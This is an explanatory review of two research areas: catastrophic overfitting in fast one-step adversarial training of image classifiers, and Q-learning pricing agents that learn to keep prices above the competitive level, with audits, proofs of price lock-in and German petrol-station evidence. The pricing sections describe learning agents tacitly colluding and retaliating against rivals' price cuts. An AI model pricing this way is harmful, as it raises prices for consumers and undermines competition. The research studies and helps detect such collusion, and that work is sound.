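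Two details complicate Pan's account. Pan trained with softened labels, which assign the correct class only part of the probability. Under the standard formula, the loss at Pan's setting cannot fall below about 1.4, while random guessing gives a loss of about 2.3, so a large gain in accuracy may change the loss only slightly. Pan also reports that in plain FGSM training the drift has a consistent direction and eventually shifts the average, which random wandering alone would not explain.

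Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that after the collapse, a new decision boundary had formed between the original image and the point where the full FGSM step lands, so smaller steps fooled the classifier more often than full ones. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) call this epsilon overfitting. One of their classifiers, trained with a fixed limit of 8/255, did well against FGSM steps of 6/255 and badly against steps of 2/255. Training had lowered the classifier's loss near the points the attack reached, but left it vulnerable in other parts of the allowed range.

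Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw a different weakness develop with a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that sets its step length by estimating the distance to the nearest decision boundary. The attack's steps became shorter until they no longer worked, and no new boundary appeared along its path. The same training goal had disabled two attack formulas in different ways, so the problem isn't limited to FGSM.

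Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a model learns to respond to a trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the classifier almost completely loses features shared by several classes. These accounts could describe different aspects of one event.

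### Remedies and where they hold

Multi-step training is the most reliable remedy, because it is harder for a classifier to mislead an attack that recalculates its direction at each step. At ε = 8/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 50.48% accuracy against PGD after ten-step training and 0.00% after FGSM training. But two steps may not be enough, since de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) found in *Make Some Noise* that two-step PGD training also collapsed at larger values of ε.

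Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed a fix that needs less computation, which starts the single step from a random point within the allowed range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this raised the largest workable ε only from 6/255 to 9/255, with accuracy falling to 0% at 10/255. They argued that random starts help because they make the final change smaller on average, and the linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. When they shortened the ordinary FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 and stopped training before any collapse, accuracy was 45.35%, almost the same as with random starts (45.60%).

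Their own remedy, GradAlign, targets the distortion directly by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby and penalising the classifier when the two point in different directions. A classifier with a nearly constant gradient can't weaken FGSM in the way described above. Training with this penalty requires computing a second derivative, which is slow, and the strength of the penalty needs tuning. On one combination of network and dataset, de Jorge and colleagues could not find a setting that worked for ε of 6/255 or more.

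De Jorge and colleagues instead developed N-FGSM, which adds stronger random noise, typically up to twice ε, and calculates the attack from the noisy image without pulling the result back into the allowed range. It avoided collapse in most of their tests with about a third of GradAlign's computation. Its changes to the image are larger on average than those of FGSM with random starts, so noise can't help only by making the changes smaller. The amount of noise matters, though. When they raised the step to 1.5 times ε and kept the noise at ε, accuracy fell to zero.

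*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast methods using the same network and training schedule. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, with the spread over three runs.

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with random starts | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 minutes |
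| N-FGSM (stronger noise) | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 32 minutes |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 94 minutes |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 minutes |

For these scores, Pan and Yao kept the version of each classifier that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images, so a run could collapse later without affecting its score. This helps explain why plain FGSM gets 37% here but 0% in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's test of the final weights. Scores for random starts vary widely, which suggests that the method still depends heavily on luck.

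Success on CIFAR-10 also doesn't guarantee success on other datasets. Teymourian and colleagues tested N-FGSM on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, and measured only 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack. AAER, which penalises "abnormal" attacks that lower the loss instead of raising it, reached 1.89%. A few of these attacks appear before the collapse, according to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Teymourian and colleagues searched for settings that would make the older methods work well on both PathMNIST and the usual datasets, but found none.

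Teymourian and colleagues' own method, SORA, reached 35.54% on PathMNIST. It uses gradients already calculated during training to estimate how sharply the loss surface bends, and shortens the step when a full one would overshoot. On CIFAR-10 it almost always used the longest allowed step, while on PathMNIST it adjusted the length throughout training, which suggests that CIFAR-10 is an easy test. The researchers attribute SORA's success partly to varied step sizes. In their PathMNIST experiments, however, removing the random variation barely changed accuracy against PGD (45.56% to 45.35%), while removing the adaptive step length reduced it to 17.23%.

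Pan repairs the classifier's weights instead of changing the attack. The method keeps a running average of the weights during training, and resets the current weights to that average if accuracy against PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best. Pan combined this with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the classifier's outputs on original and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the resets and none of four did with them. Average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, almost matching multi-step training. But only one of the four runs triggered a reset, and Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The method also fails with plain FGSM, because the averaged weights gradually collapse too.

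Pan's method still relies on a stronger attack to detect the collapse, though only once per epoch on 1,000 images. The timing of the reset also matters. In one run, resetting at the first sign of collapse led to a final accuracy of 50.61%, while resetting one epoch later led to 7.94%. Teymourian and colleagues offer an earlier signal, the agreement between the gradients before and after the attack step. In their example, this agreement began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy against FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

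Tramèr and colleagues had made the training attacks less dependent on the classifier being trained. In their ensemble adversarial training, some attacks come from other classifiers whose weights stay fixed, so the classifier in training can't weaken those attacks. With two such sources, the loss caused by the one-step attack on Inception v3 rose from 7% to 13% of the loss caused by the multi-step attack. With three, it reached 18%, close to the 19% of an ordinary model. The highest error rate from attacks borrowed from models not used in training fell from 40.8% to about 34%. Multi-step attacks calculated from the classifier's own weights still succeeded, so the method reduced the masking but didn't make the classifier fully robust.

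### An attacker with nothing to gain

Catastrophic overfitting is not tacit collusion, because FGSM receives no reward and can't change its strategy. It resembles a comfortable equilibrium only on the defender's side. It is also an example of weak search in a zero-sum game, but here the defender's own training weakened the search.

A learning attacker differs because it would lose reward when its attacks stopped working. If the attacker sees only the defender's answers and a score, the defender also can't mislead it by distorting the defender's own gradient. But the defender's answers still determine which attacks earn a reward, and so what the attacker learns. Tramèr and colleagues considered training a second network to generate the attacks, but expected this to need careful tuning to avoid similar degenerate solutions, in which the generator or the classifier overpowers the other. They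 did not test this, and chose fixed models as the simpler approach.

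## Q-learning pricing agents that learned to charge above the competitive price

Two firms that sell similar products each earn more when the other competes less, whereas the one-step attack on image classifiers gained nothing by becoming weaker. Economists have therefore asked whether pricing programs that learn by trial and error, each rewarded only for its own firm's profit, would learn to keep prices high together. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a simulated market. The agents could not communicate, started with no knowledge of the market and were not instructed to cooperate, yet they consistently settled on prices above the competitive level.

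### How Q-learning works

The agents used Q-learning, a method Watkins introduced in 1989. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with a row for every situation, or state, and a column for every action. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit the agent will earn if it takes that action in that state and then always chooses the action with the highest estimate. For these pricing agents, the state is the pair of prices the two firms charged in the last period, and the action is the price to charge now.

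The total gives less weight to later profit, multiplying it by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, for each period of delay. At δ = 0.95, the value Calvano and colleagues used, a unit of profit counts as 0.95 units if it arrives in the next period and about 0.60 if it arrives ten periods from now. At δ = 0, only the current period would count.

After each period, the agent updates a single cell, the one for the state s it was in and the action a it took:

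new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · (highest value in the row for s′)]

π is the profit the agent just earned, and s′ is the state that followed. The term in square brackets is a new estimate of the action's value, and the learning rate α sets how far the cell moves towards it.

Suppose both agents charged 1.78 in the last period, and one of them now tries 1.62 while the other stays at 1.78. In the simulated market, the cut earns a profit of 0.355, compared with 0.323 for staying at 1.78. For illustration, say that the cell for this move held 6.40 and that the highest value in the row for the new state is 6.00, a low figure because the rival has usually answered such cuts by lowering its own price. With α = 0.15, the new value is:

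0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 0.95 × 6.00) = 6.35

The price cut raised profit by 10% for one period, but its value in the Q-table still fell. If both agents charged 1.78 forever, each would earn a discounted total of 0.323 / (1 − 0.95) = 6.46. Once the table's value for staying at 1.78 is close to 6.46, the agent will choose to stay rather than cut.

The agent updates a cell only when it takes that cell's action in that cell's state, so it also has to try prices that look poor. With probability ε it picks a price at random, and otherwise it picks the price with the highest value. Calvano and colleagues made this exploration fade by setting ε = e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods so far and a larger β makes exploration fade faster. With β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, an agent chooses at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but only about 2% of the time after a million.

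Q-learning converges to the best policy under mild conditions when a single agent learns in an environment whose rules stay fixed. This guarantee doesn't hold when two agents learn at once, because the profit from any price depends on a rival whose behaviour keeps changing. Researchers can only run the agents, then check whether their behaviour became stable and what it was.

### The simulated market

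In the main experiments, two agents set prices at the same moment, period after period, each for one firm. Buyers choose between the two products and buying neither. With the baseline settings, the demand for firm 1 is:

q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

Each unit costs the firm 1 to supply, so its profit for the period is (p₁ − 1) · q₁.

The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single period. In this market it is about 1.47 and gives each firm a profit of 0.223. The monopoly price, which maximizes the firms' combined profit, is about 1.92 and gives each firm 0.337. The game is far from zero-sum, since moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises both firms' profits by about half. But in a single period, either firm could earn still more by undercutting a rival that charges the monopoly price.

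The agents chose from 15 equally spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. They remembered both agents' prices from the previous period, so each agent's Q-table had 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell started at the discounted profit its price would earn against a rival that chose at random.

Calvano and colleagues tried 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25 with 100 values of β up to 2 × 10⁻⁵, and ran 1,000 sessions for each combination. A session ended when neither agent's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods in a row, or after a billion periods. Nearly all sessions converged, after about 400,000 periods when exploration was brief and several million when it was extensive. The average was 850,000 at the middle of the range.

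### The profit gain

To measure how far the agents had moved from competition, Calvano and colleagues defined the profit gain:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is a firm's average profit after convergence, π_N its profit at the competitive price and π_M its profit at the monopoly price. Δ is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. If both firms charge 1.78, for example, Δ is just under 0.9.

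Across all combinations of α and β, the average profit gain was between 70% and 90%. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but seldom as high as the monopoly price. Most of the detailed results come from one combination, α = 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, where the average profit gain was 85%. The two agents converged on the same constant price in only 28% of the sessions with this combination. In another 37% they charged different constant prices, and in the rest their prices cycled, usually over two periods.

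Agents might charge high prices without having learned a collusive strategy. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learning firms restricted their output even when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Such firms cannot sustain collusion by punishing a rival. Calvano and colleagues suspect that those agents had failed to learn the best strategy, so they calculated each of their own agents' best reply to its rival's final strategy. In about half the sessions of the detailed experiment, both agents were making that reply at the prices they had settled on. On average, the agents' discounted profit was only 0.2% below what the best reply would have earned.

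Calvano and colleagues also tested conditions in which competitive pricing was the only equilibrium. Agents without memory and agents with a low discount factor earned only a little more than the competitive profit. At a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain was 16%, most of which could come from the price grid, since the nearest available price above the competitive one would produce about 12%. As the discount factor fell below 0.35, the profit gain rose slightly, contrary to theory. They attribute this to the discount factor also changing how much weight the update gives to new information.

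### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested what would happen to an agent that undercut its rival. After the agents' strategies had converged, the researchers lowered one agent's price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most against the rival's current price. Both agents then went back to following the strategies they had learned.

When one agent cuts its price, the rival keeps its usual price for that period, because its choice depends only on the previous period's prices. In the next period, the rival lowers its price sharply. The first agent typically keeps its price low or lowers it further, although it is free to return to its old price. Both prices then climb back, in most cases reaching their old level after five to seven periods. Even at their lowest, average prices stay well above the competitive level.

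Calvano and colleagues repeated the test with every possible price cut and tabulated the responses by starting price in a 2019 draft of the paper. The figures below are for agents that had both settled on 1.78, the most common shared price.

| Forced price | Rival's next move | Cutting agent's next move | Share of cuts that lost money overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 13% lower | 9% higher | 99% |
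| 1.54 | 13% lower | no change | 97% |
| 1.62 | 13% lower | 4% lower | 97% |
| 1.74 | 13% lower | 11% lower | 98% |

Both agents charge roughly 1.55 in the period after a price cut, whatever its size, so the rival reacts to a cut of 0.04 in almost the same way as to one of 0.35.

On average, a price cut reduced the discounted profit of the agent that made it by about 3%. This is plausible because undercutting from 1.78 to 1.62 earns an extra 0.032 once, which is 0.5% of a total discounted profit of 6.46. A few periods of lower prices are enough to cancel that gain.

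Calvano and colleagues interpret the response as punishment, for reasons beyond the loss of profit. After a small cut, both prices fall further than the cut itself, which would not be expected if the system were merely drifting back to its resting point. The agent that made the cut also lowers its price, or keeps it low, even though the rival's last price was still high. This is consistent with a Q-table that already reflects the rival's usual reply. Across the whole range of α and β, stronger responses also went with higher profits (correlation 0.76). On this interpretation, the agents meet even Harrington's strict definition of collusion, which requires a scheme of rewards and punishments. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reproduces this response but questions what it is evidence of.

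No pair of agents learned to punish a single deviation by ending cooperation for good, a strategy theorists often study. Random exploration makes deviations unavoidable during training, so a pair using that strategy would soon have become stuck at low prices. In 92% of sessions, the agents returned to their long-run prices from all 225 states.

### More firms, unequal firms and changing markets

Calvano and colleagues then varied the market, keeping the same α and β except where the table notes more exploration.

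| Change to the baseline | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Three firms, with more exploration | about 75% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm with half the other's costs | 76% |
| One firm with a quarter of the other's costs | 71% |
| Large random changes in demand | 70% |
| One firm that enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |

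The agents colluded less when there were more firms, as economic theory predicts, but part of the decline came from the difficulty of learning. A third firm enlarges each agent's table from 3,375 cells to about 50,000, and a fourth to more than 750,000, so the same amount of exploration visits each cell far less often. More exploration therefore recovers some of the lost profit gain. Punishments tended to be longer and harsher in these larger markets.

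Unequal costs hindered collusion less than economists usually assume. Firms with different costs have to settle both how high prices should be and how to divide the profit, which seems hard without communicating. The agents managed it, but in a way that favoured the less efficient firm. When one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's, the ratio of actual to competitive profit was 1.44 times as high for the high-cost firm as for the low-cost firm. Maximising combined profit would require the efficient firm to take more of the market and the other to accept less without payment. The agents' division of profit partly explains why the profit gain was lower when costs were unequal.

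Random entry and exit weakened collusion more than anything else in the table. Fewer than 10% of those sessions reached an equilibrium, punishments for price cuts were mild, and a sizeable fraction of the cuts were profitable.

### New partners and the time learning takes

The high prices also depended on which partner an agent had. Calvano and colleagues paired converged agents with agents from other sessions and switched exploration off. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below 85% in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Testing a trained model with partners from other training runs is called cross-play. Here it showed that each pair had developed its own way of coordinating, which did not work at first with a new partner.

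The agents need hundreds of thousands of periods to converge, which would take years even if each period lasted only a few minutes. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique of this research, concludes that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before convergence, and that firms could train their agents in simulation before using them. But a firm that trains its agent alone cannot train it with the rival it will meet, and the drop to 20% shows how much that matters. Co-training an attacker and a defender avoids this difficulty because the two models train together from the start and can continue to do so for the whole run.

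### Agents that take turns

In real markets, competing programs may rarely change their prices at the same moment. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, studied two Q-learning agents that take turns setting prices for identical products. The agent with the lower price gets all the customers, and the two agents share them when their prices are equal. Supplying the product costs nothing, prices range from 0 to 1, and the monopoly price is 0.5.

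An agent in this market needs only its rival's current price as its state. With seven possible prices, its table has 49 cells. Each price stays in force for two periods, so Klein changed the bracketed part of the update to include both:

π(this period) + δ · π(next period, after the rival's move) + δ² · (highest value in the new row)

In the main experiment, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in a collusive equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark. In 241 of these, both agents charged the monopoly price of 0.5. Klein then forced one agent to cut its price in those 241 runs. This set off a downward price spiral, and the agent lost more than it had gained from the cut. In each run the price later jumped back to 0.5 in one step, but the jumps came at different times, so the average price across runs rose gradually.

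But when Klein allowed 25 prices, almost no runs reached an equilibrium. The agents undercut each other in small steps until one jumped to a high price and the undercutting began again. The same agent always made the jump, which is costly because its rival keeps all the customers until prices meet again. Average profits still exceeded the competitive benchmark. Two learners can therefore keep prices high without reaching an equilibrium, and one may benefit much more than the other.

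Klein's agents learned to retaliate without any record of earlier prices. They could do this because the firms took turns setting prices, so the rival's price was still in force when an agent moved. Klein concludes that requiring both firms to set prices simultaneously, without using past prices, would prevent the collusion in this market.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how adopting the software affected competition. Because no public record shows which stations adopted it, they searched each station's price history for sudden changes in four measures: how many times a day it changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly its prices responded to crude oil costs and to local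 weather. They counted a station as an adopter if its sharpest changes in at least two of these measures fell within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes occurred in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't, so simply comparing their profits could mislead. Assad and colleagues instead estimated the effect of adoption using the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, as a proxy for a decision at the brand's headquarters. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report the main figures in a summary with the same title. Adoption raised margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, by roughly 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where every station had adopted, compared with markets where none had. Klein cites an older figure of 28% for pairs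 of competing stations, which comes from a 2020 working paper.

In a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues linked pricing software to higher margins only at stations that had local competitors, which suggests that it affected competition. If the software had raised margins in another way, such as by predicting demand more accurately, stations without local competitors should have benefited too. Clark and Ershov also report that in markets where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to cut its price immediately after a competitor did, while its response to price increases did not change.

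This resembles the retaliation in the simulations, but it cannot show what the programs learned or whether they learned it from each other. The researchers inferred adoption from prices, never observed the software, and do not know whether competing stations used the same product. If they did, a shared program using data from all its customers could have coordinated their prices without separate programs adapting to one another. Quick responses to price cuts could also come from a hand-written price-matching rule. In the 2020 working paper, margins rose gradually. Klein considers this consistent with programs learning to coordinate, but station owners slowly changing their settings could produce the same pattern.

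The study also does not show that Q-learning in particular raises prices outside the laboratory. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms use it widely, and Klein thinks it unlikely that any commercial program relies on it alone. In the simulations, researchers could read every cell of the Q-table and force a price cut to see what followed. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could similarly test commercial software in simulated markets, where a program that retaliates against price cuts to keep prices high would stand out.

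## What keeps the pricing agents' prices high

When Calvano and colleagues forced a pricing agent to undercut its rival, both prices fell for a few periods and the agent that made the cut lost money. Researchers have two explanations for why such agents keep their prices high. One, called punishment, is that the agents have learned that a rival will respond to undercutting with low prices of its own, so undercutting doesn't pay. The other, called lock-in, is that undercutting would pay, but the agents stopped experimenting before they found that out. In a 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues called the high prices genuine collusion in the first case and spurious collusion in the second.

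If punishment keeps prices high, no plan of undercutting should earn more than charging the usual price once the rival has reacted. If lock-in keeps them high, there should be an undercutting plan that earns more but that neither agent tries. Both explanations can be partly true, because retaliation may make some price cuts unprofitable and leave others worthwhile.

### An audit of frozen agents

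In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 new pairs of Q-learning agents in the same simulated market, for 2 million periods each. They then froze the Q-tables, so the agents no longer learned or explored, and examined the strategies in them.

They measured collusion with a price index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The pairs averaged 0.67, which is roughly comparable to the 85% profit gain in the original experiment, because two agents that both charge 1.78 score 0.68 on price but almost 0.9 on profit.

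The response to a forced price cut also reappeared. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, by 0.30 on average. In 1,006 pairs, prices returned to their earlier pattern, after 4.7 periods on average. The cut lost money in 92% of pairs. On average, it earned an extra 0.035 in the first period and lost 0.208 afterwards.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then ran five tests of whether this response is punishment. In the first, they forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level for a single period, which helps the rival. In 960 pairs the rival cut its price anyway, to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered as they had after a cut. Epivent and Lambin had already reported this pattern. In theory, a punishment rule can respond to any departure from the usual price, so this result doesn't rule punishment out. But it is hard to see why agents that had learned to deter undercutting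 would respond the same way to a price rise.

They also tested the agents against an opponent that does punish, a simple program that charges a high price until someone undercuts it and the competitive price forever after. Starting from high prices, 77% of the 2,048 agents undercut it within four periods and never cooperated with it again. Against nine scripted opponents, the agents averaged only 0.155 on the price index. But the agents had never met these programs in training, so their tables contained little relevant experience. The result shows that the agents have no general grasp of punishment, but retaliation could still matter within a trained pair.

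Each agent's reaction to its rival's last price had little relation to the reply that would earn it the most in a single period (the average rank correlation was 0.18). This is weak evidence against punishment, because the reactions of an agent that punishes or cooperates would also differ from that reply.

Another test examined the agents' return to high prices after a price cut. With both tables frozen, the two prices in one period determine the two prices in the next. Only 225 combinations of prices exist, so prices must eventually become constant or repeat in a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every starting combination led to the same constant prices or cycle. These agents return to their usual prices after any disturbance, so their return after a price cut doesn't show whether they have a rule for responding to price cuts. Agents that punish a cut briefly and then go back to high prices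 would also return from every starting combination. Training strengthened the tendency to return. Trained pairs returned in 99% of trials and took about 5 periods, while pairs with random tables returned in 70% and took about 14.

Finally, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote punishment rules by hand into tables the same size as the trained agents' tables. An agent using one table punished a five-period price cut for exactly five periods, and an agent using another punished it permanently. The trained agents' tables were therefore large enough to hold a clear punishment rule, although training had not produced one.

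### Deviations that would pay

The most direct evidence for lock-in comes from calculating what each agent could have earned. If the rival's table is frozen, an agent faces an environment with fixed rules and 225 states, so dynamic programming, a method for finding the best sequence of choices, can compute the agent's most profitable plan exactly. The plan can depart from the usual price any number of times, and the calculation accounts for every reaction of the rival.

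Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the best plan earned an average of 17.5% more discounted profit than the agent's learned strategy. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were playing their best plan, and in only one pair were both agents doing so.

A single price cut can lose money even though a longer plan would make money. In the forced-cut test, the agent departs from its table for one period and then follows it again, and the table often keeps the agent's price low for a while. An agent with a plan can instead choose each price to exploit the rival's next move. Retaliation therefore discourages a single cut followed by a return to the table, but not the most profitable deviations.

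The 17.5% figure is hard to reconcile with the original experiment, in which both agents were making their best reply in about half of the sessions and the average loss was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier calculation considered only one step away from the learned strategy. If it considered whole plans, the difference must come from training. In either case, training explains at least some of the difference. The audit's main runs lasted a fixed time and restarted from random prices every 10,000 periods, whereas the original agents trained without restarts until their strategies were stable. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs in the original way, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. The gain did not disappear, but five pairs are too few to establish its size.

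### Agents with new partners

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired frozen agents from separate runs. Over 2,000 random pairings, the price index fell 80%, from 0.669 to 0.134, and in 7.4% of the pairings average prices were below the competitive level. Agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price did no better together (0.138), so they lacked a shared way of returning to that price. Calvano and colleagues saw a similar drop when they re-paired their agents, but those agents kept learning and recovered most of the loss.

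Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the collusion is a convention specific to the pair, not a strategy that either agent would take to a new partner. This doesn't settle the dispute over punishment, because a punishment scheme developed by one pair could also fail when an agent faces an unfamiliar partner. But tests within the original pair are weak evidence of how an agent will behave outside it.

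### How agents lock in a price

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that Q-learning firms can keep charging a high price without ever learning whether undercutting would pay. The firms experiment for a fixed number of periods and afterwards always choose the price with the highest value in their tables. While experimenting, they pick each price with probability proportional to e^(value / temperature), so a higher temperature makes the choice more random.

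Two conditions at the end of the experiments are enough for lock-in, if every firm meets them:

- The high price has the highest recorded value, both in the current state and in the state where all firms have just charged it.
- In the state where all firms have just charged the high price, no other price has a recorded value above π_C / (1 − δ), where π_C is the profit per period at the high price. This is the value of earning that profit forever.

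The rest follows in four steps:

1. Every firm charges the high price, because it has the highest recorded value.
2. Each firm updates only the cell for the price it charged. In the following periods, the value in that cell moves towards π_C / (1 − δ).
3. No other price has a recorded value above that level, so the high price stays on top.
4. The firms never try another price in this state, so the other cells never change, however wrong they are.

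In the market of Calvano and colleagues, charging 1.78 forever is worth 6.46 if the rival does the same. Suppose an agent's table has the invented values 6.30 for staying at 1.78 and 6.00 for cutting to 1.62. The agent stays, and the value for staying climbs towards 6.46. If the rival would in fact never react to a cut, charging 1.62 in every period would be worth 0.355 / (1 − 0.95) = 7.10, about 10% more than 6.46, but the agent never tries it and so never corrects the 6.00.

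The agent eventually corrects an error in the other direction. If the table gave 6.90 for staying and 6.80 for cutting, the value for staying would fall towards 6.46. Once it fell below 6.80, the agent would try cutting and learn its true value. Lock-in therefore depends on estimates that are too pessimistic about undercutting.

Chica and colleagues also show that firms can reach this position from a table of zeros. Suppose that every firm happens to draw the high price in every period of the experiments. The value of the high price grows while the untried prices stay at zero, so both conditions hold when the experiments end. The probability of this sequence is very small but above zero, and it rises when the firms explore less, learn faster or earn more at the high price. With two firms and 15 prices, their lower bound on the probability of lock-in is at most 1 in 15⁴, or about 1 in 50,000.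 The bound counts only one of the many ways to reach lock-in, so it does not estimate how often lock-in happens, and the true probability may be much higher.

The same proof works for any price that yields a profit, including the competitive one. So lock-in can explain why a high price lasts, but not why the agents in the simulations so often arrived at high prices.

The two conditions can also hold because of punishment. Agents that explore for a long time revise their estimate of the value of undercutting many times, and the estimate may end up low because rivals retaliated. Chica and colleagues describe tables that contain a full punishment strategy, which the firms never carry out because nobody undercuts. They also describe "naive collusion", in which a firm charges the high price whatever its rival did. An observer who saw only the prices could not tell these cases apart.

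Lopes de Moraes and De Losso favour an explanation like lock-in for the agents in the audit. As exploration fades, the agents visit fewer states, so most of the table keeps its starting values or reflects only a handful of visits. They reasoned that a finer price grid should weaken coordination because the same amount of exploration has to cover more cells. The price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.24 with 100. Calvano and colleagues still measured a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices, but they let their agents train until their strategies were stable. The agents in the audit trained for 2 million periods on a table of a million cells, so the decline may partly reflect unfinished training.

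### Updating, exploration and memory

If lock-in occurs because agents leave some prices untried, an agent that can learn about prices without charging them should escape it. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes compared two updating rules. An agent with asynchronous updating, the rule in ordinary Q-learning, revises only the value of the price it charged. An agent with synchronous updating revises the value of every price, using an estimate of the profit each would have earned. According to Chica and colleagues, agents with asynchronous updating could sustain prices close to the monopoly level, while those with synchronous updating priced competitively.

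This comparison is strong evidence that prices can stay high without punishment. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note, the agents were myopic, meaning they valued only current profit, so the threat of later punishment could not have influenced them. The drawback of synchronous updating is that a firm must know enough about demand to estimate the profits it would have earned at other prices.

Continued exploration can have a similar effect. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers that estimate demand from their own prices and sales and ignore their rivals' prices. In one of their simulated markets, a seller's average demand is:

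2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price

The sellers maximise revenue, which gives a competitive price of about 1.56 and a collusive price of about 2.08. Suppose the two sellers' prices happen to rise and fall together. When a seller raises its price by 1, its sales fall by only 0.6, because its rival's price also rises and sends some customers its way. The seller mistakenly estimates its demand as 2.5 − 0.6 × price, for which the best price is 2.5 / 1.2 = 2.08, the collusive price.

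Independent random price changes expose the mistake because they separate the effect of a seller's own price from the effect of its rival's. When Wu and Zeevi let these changes fade over time, prices could settle at many different levels. Of three runs with identical settings, one ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one at neither. When the random changes continued at full strength, prices converged to the competitive level, but the sellers kept losing revenue to the experiments. Sellers that included their rivals' prices in the estimate avoided this loss. They also earned more than sellers that ignored rivals' prices, and markets with such sellers in them became competitive.

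More exploration doesn't always lower prices, though. In Calvano and colleagues' three-firm market, a longer period of exploration raised the profit gain, but that exploration eventually faded. Agents keep testing whether they would do better by abandoning the prices they have settled on only if they continue to explore.

The best evidence for punishment is that Calvano and colleagues' agents earned little more than the competitive profit when they lacked either memory or patience. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, use this as one of three tests for tacit collusion between electricity generators. They retrain the agents with very little memory and a low discount factor, and check whether prices and profits fall. Both should fall if punishment sustains the prices, but a fall isn't proof, because memory and patience also change how agents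 learn.

### Are the simulations too slow and too symmetrical?

Critics have argued that these results have little bearing on real markets, because Q-learning takes too long and the competing agents are too alike. German petrol stations in the study by Assad and colleagues changed prices about once an hour on average, so a million periods would last more than a century.

In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) replies to the first complaint with a faster algorithm, soft actor-critic. It uses one neural network to estimate the value of each price and another to choose prices. Each update to a neural network also changes its estimates for similar prices, whereas an update to a Q-table changes only one cell. The algorithm can also experiment more where it is less certain. Frick ran 100 pairs of these agents in the market of Calvano and colleagues, and they reached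 prices above the competitive level within 50,000 periods. That would still take about six years with hourly price changes.

The faster agents colluded much less, with an average profit gain of about 30%, compared with 85% for Q-learning. In 36% of Frick's tests, a one-period price cut was unprofitable. In those cases the rival responded with lower prices, and then both agents' prices gradually recovered. Of these cuts, 83% remained unprofitable when the agent repeated them for five periods. In one run that Frick examined closely, the pair moved to a price near the competitive level after large cuts but not after small ones. Such a response depends on what the rival did, whereas most of the audited Q-learning pairs returned to their usual prices regardless.

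This is evidence that some agents do learn to punish. But the share of unprofitable cuts had been 41% after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, so it did not rise with prices. Frick also didn't calculate each agent's best plan against its rival, the test that most of the Q-learning agents failed.

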